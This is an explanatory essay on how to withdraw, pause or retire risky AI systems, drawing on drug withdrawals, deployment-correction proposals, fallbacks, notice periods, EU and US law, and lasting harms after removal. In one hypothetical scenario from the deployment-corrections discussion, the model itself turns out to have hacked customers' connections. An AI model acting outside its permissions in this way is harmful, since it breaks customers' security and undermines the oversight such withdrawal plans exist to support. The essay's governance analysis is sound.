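But the proposal came very late. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA revokes approval of cancer drug Pepaxto*, the FDA warned in July 2021 that patients taking Pepaxto in the follow-up trial were dying sooner, and about a year later its advisers voted 14 to 2 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. The formal procedure took only seven of the 31 months between the warning and the withdrawal. By the end, the company was no longer selling the drug in the United States, so it also had less to lose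 than the maker of Makena.

AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* points out that the new law sets no deadlines for the steps of a withdrawal. The law also does not explain every recent withdrawal, since the increase began before the reform. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* counts 35 withdrawals among 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, 18 of them after January 2021. Congress also left the standard of evidence for approval unchanged. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA's accelerated drug approval process* quotes a critic who called the law "a mixed bag" because it may shorten the period of uncertainty but does not improve the initial evidence.

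Deployers of AI could make renewal depend on evidence without a new law. A hospital could buy a diagnostic system for one year and agree to renew only if a study already under way shows that patients do at least as well with it as without it. If the study is late, the contract ends. The supplier then has a reason to finish the study, whereas under an ordinary contract it gains from delay. The contract would also have to say which updates are large enough to need a new study, since the supplier may replace the model before the results arrive.

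### Triggers written in advance

A withdrawal trigger is a written rule that states what evidence would lead to a system being paused or retired, and who decides. Unlike an expiry date or a trial deadline, it can apply whenever a danger appears. Writing the rule before launch lets people set the standard before they have a reputation or revenue to protect.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that AI developers prepare several responses to danger. The mildest is to ban particular users. Developers can also limit how many requests people send, remove features such as web browsing, forbid high-stakes uses, or take the whole model off the market. The framework applies only to hosted models.

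In one example, the trigger is clear evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, lets only safety-critical customers keep the model, and moves everyone else to the previous one until it has fixed the problem. In another example, the security team concludes by five in the morning that somebody has hacked customers' connections to a model. The team doesn't know the cause and the chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down, as the written plan allows. The team later finds that the model itself was responsible.

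O'Brien and colleagues also looked for ways to give the decision to people outside the product team. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to call for a stop. In drug trials, a board of independent experts reviews serious illnesses among participants, and either the board or the company can pause the trial. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials in this way during the Covid-19 pandemic. A similar board's finding led Merck to withdraw Vioxx. These experts did not choose the product and will not answer for lost sales, and there is evidence that new decision-makers judge old choices more freely.

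The hard part is choosing the threshold. Suppose a safe version of a system makes one serious error a month on average, and a dangerous version makes four. If errors occur independently, a trigger of three errors in a month catches the dangerous version quickly but will probably also go off for the safe version within a year.

| Errors in a month that set off the trigger | Chance of a false alarm within a year (safe version) | Chance of catching the dangerous version in the first month | Within three months |
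|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 76% | 99% |
| 5 | 4% | 37% | 75% |

Staff begin to ignore alarms when many are false. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest matching the threshold to the response. For example, three errors could lead to an investigation and a ban on new uses, and five could lead to a pause. Counting errors does not work for a disaster that must not happen even once, so the trigger has to be something that would come before it, such as a near miss, a failed test or an agent acting outside its permissions.

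Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal, though they were already using some of the tools in 2023. They ban accounts, filter dangerous answers and reserve some models for trusted organisations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, goes further by committing companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are no longer acceptable.

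Under the code, however, the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets them. This is a weaker check than an independent board applying a numerical threshold set in advance. Lawyers and journalists can quote a published threshold if the company crosses it and keeps the model running, which makes the threshold useful to people outside the company but gives developers a reason to avoid setting a precise one.

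### Fallbacks, registers and practice shutdowns

A rule that triggers withdrawal is much easier to follow if people can still do their work without the system. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and their customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, especially where an interruption could hurt somebody. They also want contracts to state that the developer may restrict or remove the model, so that customers cannot claim they weren't warned.

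The earlier worked example gives a rough value for a fallback. Pausing the system during the one-year test was $13 million better, on average, than keeping it running, but only because temporary arrangements cost $2 million. If there is a one in ten chance each year of a warning that serious, an organisation could justify spending up to $1.3 million a year on keeping a fallback ready. If the chance is one in a hundred, the fallback is worth only $130,000 a year, and many organisations would be right to spend little on one.

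A register of dependencies lists every team and program that uses the system, with a person to contact and how long each would need to switch. The simplest way to build one is to give each user a separate access key that stops working after, say, six months. Anyone who still needs the system has to ask for a new key, which updates the list. With a record like this, the Pentagon would probably have found its smaller uses of Claude sooner. But a register misses people who copy results from someone else's report, and it goes out of date unless somebody is responsible for updating it.

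A practice shutdown can reveal dependencies that are missing from the register. Google's engineers give an example in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Many of the company's programs used an internal service called Chubby, which failed so rarely that other teams began to build products that could not work without it. When it did fail, those products failed too. The engineers now switch Chubby off in any quarter when it has been more reliable than its target, which exposes new dependencies soon after teams create them.

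People have no reason to prepare for the absence of a service that never fails, so Chubby's engineers give them one by planning outages. This example is good evidence that planned outages can reveal hidden dependencies in software, although it comes from the people who designed the practice. It is much weaker evidence about whether staff can still do a job by hand.

An emergency plan that says "switch to manual" is little evidence that staff can work without an AI system until they have tried it. A hospital could test this by turning off its diagnostic software in one department for a day, with extra staff on hand, and measuring how long the work takes and how many mistakes people make. The test should include employees who joined after the software arrived, since they may never have worked without it.

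Practice shutdowns make service worse on the day and could harm a patient. The person who ordered the exercise would then take the blame, so officials have the same incentive to avoid practice shutdowns as real ones. Short exercises at quiet times reduce the danger, and if a rule requires every department to take part, no single manager has to defend the decision.

### Notice periods with an exception

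Customers can adapt to a withdrawal more easily if they know the date in advance. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises business customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised versions. It may retire a preview model with only about two weeks' notice, and it advises against building important products on one. If there are safety or compliance concerns, OpenAI may retire any of these models sooner, with as much notice as is reasonably possible.

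OpenAI appears to keep to its schedule. On 11 June 2026 it announced that the original GPT-5 would leave the API exactly six months later, and named its replacement. The oldest version of GPT-4o was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, more than eight months after ordinary ChatGPT users lost the model. In some cases a customer can also keep using an old model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity. OpenAI does not say whether it would allow this for a model it had retired for being dangerous.

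OpenAI did not give safety as the reason for any of the retirements it listed between early 2025 and July 2026. Those retirements show that scheduled notice works, but they are little guide to how a withdrawal for safety reasons would go. Customers who have always had months to adapt will probably expect to have months again. A developer could make the possibility of a faster withdrawal more believable by stating the shortest notice it might give and asking its largest customers to rehearse changing models within that time.

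In the worked example, expected harm is $20 million a year, so six months' notice adds $10 million and two weeks' notice adds about $0.8 million. The longer notice is worth it only if it saves customers more than $9 million in disruption. For a model that is merely out of date, expected harm is close to zero, so six months' notice is easy to justify.

The preview category may be the most useful part of the policy. Developers use it to tell customers not to depend too heavily on a model while the developer is still learning about it, which makes the model easier to withdraw when surprises are most likely. But developers lose sales because cautious businesses will wait, so they have an incentive to drop the label early.

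### Legal powers

A regulator can overcome an owner's reluctance to withdraw a system if it has the legal power and the evidence. Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 79 lets a national authority that finds a risky system in breach order the same steps, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

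Article 82 also lets the authority order a company to remove the risk from a system that obeys every rule but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This matters for systems with no record of harm, because the owner's best defence will often be that it has complied with the law and nobody has been hurt.

Most of these powers will have little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028, because before then an authority usually has no breach to act on. But the European Commission's power to request the withdrawal of a general-purpose model has applied since 2 August 2026.

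American law offers less. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

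An approval requirement like Schiff's would let the regulator withdraw a system by revoking its approval, as the FDA could with Makena. Liability takes effect earlier, because a company's lawyers and insurers will ask about a danger before any regulator does. Neither guarantees a fast withdrawal. In the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, withdrawals that courts and agencies enforced took longer than voluntary ones, and the Pepaxto case shows that a quick procedure helps only after somebody decides to start it.

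### Paying for the replacement

Sometimes the organisation that has to pay for a withdrawal gets little of the benefit. The United States faced this problem when it decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its telephone and internet networks. Officials were acting on a warning that China could use the equipment to spy on Americans or disrupt communications. Small rural companies that had bought the equipment because it was cheap would have had to pay to replace it for the sake of national security.

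In 2020, Congress created a fund to repay these companies and provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, then approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could at first cover only about 40% of each company's claim. Many companies kept some of the old equipment in service while they waited for the rest of the money. Congress authorised another $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after it passed the original law.

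The programme shows that public money can make a withdrawal possible where an order alone might have closed rural networks. But the government underestimated W, the cost of removal, and its partial payment left companies to cover much of the expense while much of the risk to the public remained. A government that wanted hospitals or water companies to drop a dangerous AI system quickly would need to find out who uses it and what replacing it would cost before setting the budget. A register of dependencies would also help with this.

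Compensation moves the cost of withdrawal to taxpayers without reducing it. If deployers expect to be compensated, they have less reason to keep a fallback or to avoid a cheap product with known problems. A government can limit this by paying only for systems bought before an official warning, or by paying less to organisations that made no preparations. The second rule would be fairer to organisations that prepared, but harder on the patients and customers of those that didn't.

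### When easy withdrawal does harm

Every measure that makes it easier to stop a dangerous system also makes it easier to stop a harmless one. A government could use its powers to punish a company that criticises it or refuses its contract terms. A company could report every weakness in a competitor's model and none in its own. In the Fable 5 suspension, an order quickly took the product away from all its users while the two sides still disagreed about how serious the danger was.

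One protection is to put an expiry date on the suspension. An emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless the regulator publishes its evidence and a court or independent panel agrees to extend it. The government could still act within hours, but it would have to justify a long withdrawal. The publication requirement would work poorly for evidence that helps attackers, which the panel might have to see in private.

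Frequent withdrawals also unsettle people who rely on a service. A business that has rebuilt its software twice in a year may choose an open-weight model next time, which would leave the developer and the regulator with less control. O'Brien and colleagues worry that if a cautious developer withdraws its model, customers may move to a less cautious rival, which would gain the revenue while the total danger stays the same or grows. They suggest that developers agree on common standards, though competition law limits what rivals can settle together.

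The most basic objection to withdrawing a system is that its replacement may be worse. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany closed reactors that had not injured anybody. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal power replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Nobody can identify which people died because of the closures, so the officials who ordered them faced little blame. Differences in how easily harm can be traced to its cause can therefore favour withdrawal when people fear the old system and the harm from its replacement is hard to trace.

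A fallback carries risks too, since tired staff working from spreadsheets make mistakes. The withdrawal comparison accounts for this if p × H measures only the extra risk of keeping the system instead of using the fallback. In the worked example, if the yearly chance of the same harm is 1% with the system and 0.8% with the fallback, withdrawal avoids only $4 million of expected harm a year, less than the $5 million yearly benefit of keeping the system. An organisation should therefore test its fallback as carefully as the system it might remove.

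### What remains after removal

Some of a system's effects continue after it is withdrawn. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, studied what happened in Bangladesh after British exam boards dropped their A-level grading algorithm in 2020. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them twice.

The algorithm required teachers to grade each pupil and to rank all the pupils in order, with no ties. Every teacher said they would have graded differently if they had not had to rank pupils. When the boards abandoned the algorithm, they went back to the teachers' grades without asking for new ones, so the ranking it had required still affected their fallback.

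This evidence is documented but limited. The teachers were describing, about a year or more later, what they would have done, and nobody regraded the pupils to check. All 33 students got the same grade or a higher one after the change, so the change undid much of the damage they had complained about. Ehsan and colleagues also claim more broadly that algorithms leave lasting marks on institutions, relationships and people's wellbeing, which one unusual exam season can't establish.

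Frimpong's six kinds of "AI debris" are mainly a classification of what might go wrong: lost trust, unclear responsibility, lost skills, bad data, leftover procedures and continuing disadvantage. His best-documented example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to select claims for fraud checks. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many fell into debt, and by 2021 the government had compensated fewer than half of the recognised victims.

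Those consequences lasted long after the algorithm stopped, but most came from decisions officials had made while it was running, under very strict repayment rules. They are therefore better evidence that harm takes years to repair than that a deleted system keeps influencing decisions. The two problems need different remedies. Families who lost money need compensation, while a risk score still in somebody's file needs correcting before another official uses it.

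Frimpong proposes a checklist for organisations retiring a system: preserve a record of the decisions it influenced, investigate what went wrong, repair the harm, let people challenge old decisions and name somebody who remains responsible. He accepts that few organisations would do all this without pressure from a regulator or a customer. Some regulators already apply part of the idea. When the US Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition, it also ordered the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

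Work on the first item on the checklist has to start before launch. If a council marks every decision in which a model played a part, it can find and reopen those decisions within days of a withdrawal. Otherwise, staff may have to search years of files for them, and some affected people will never learn that a faulty system was used in their case.
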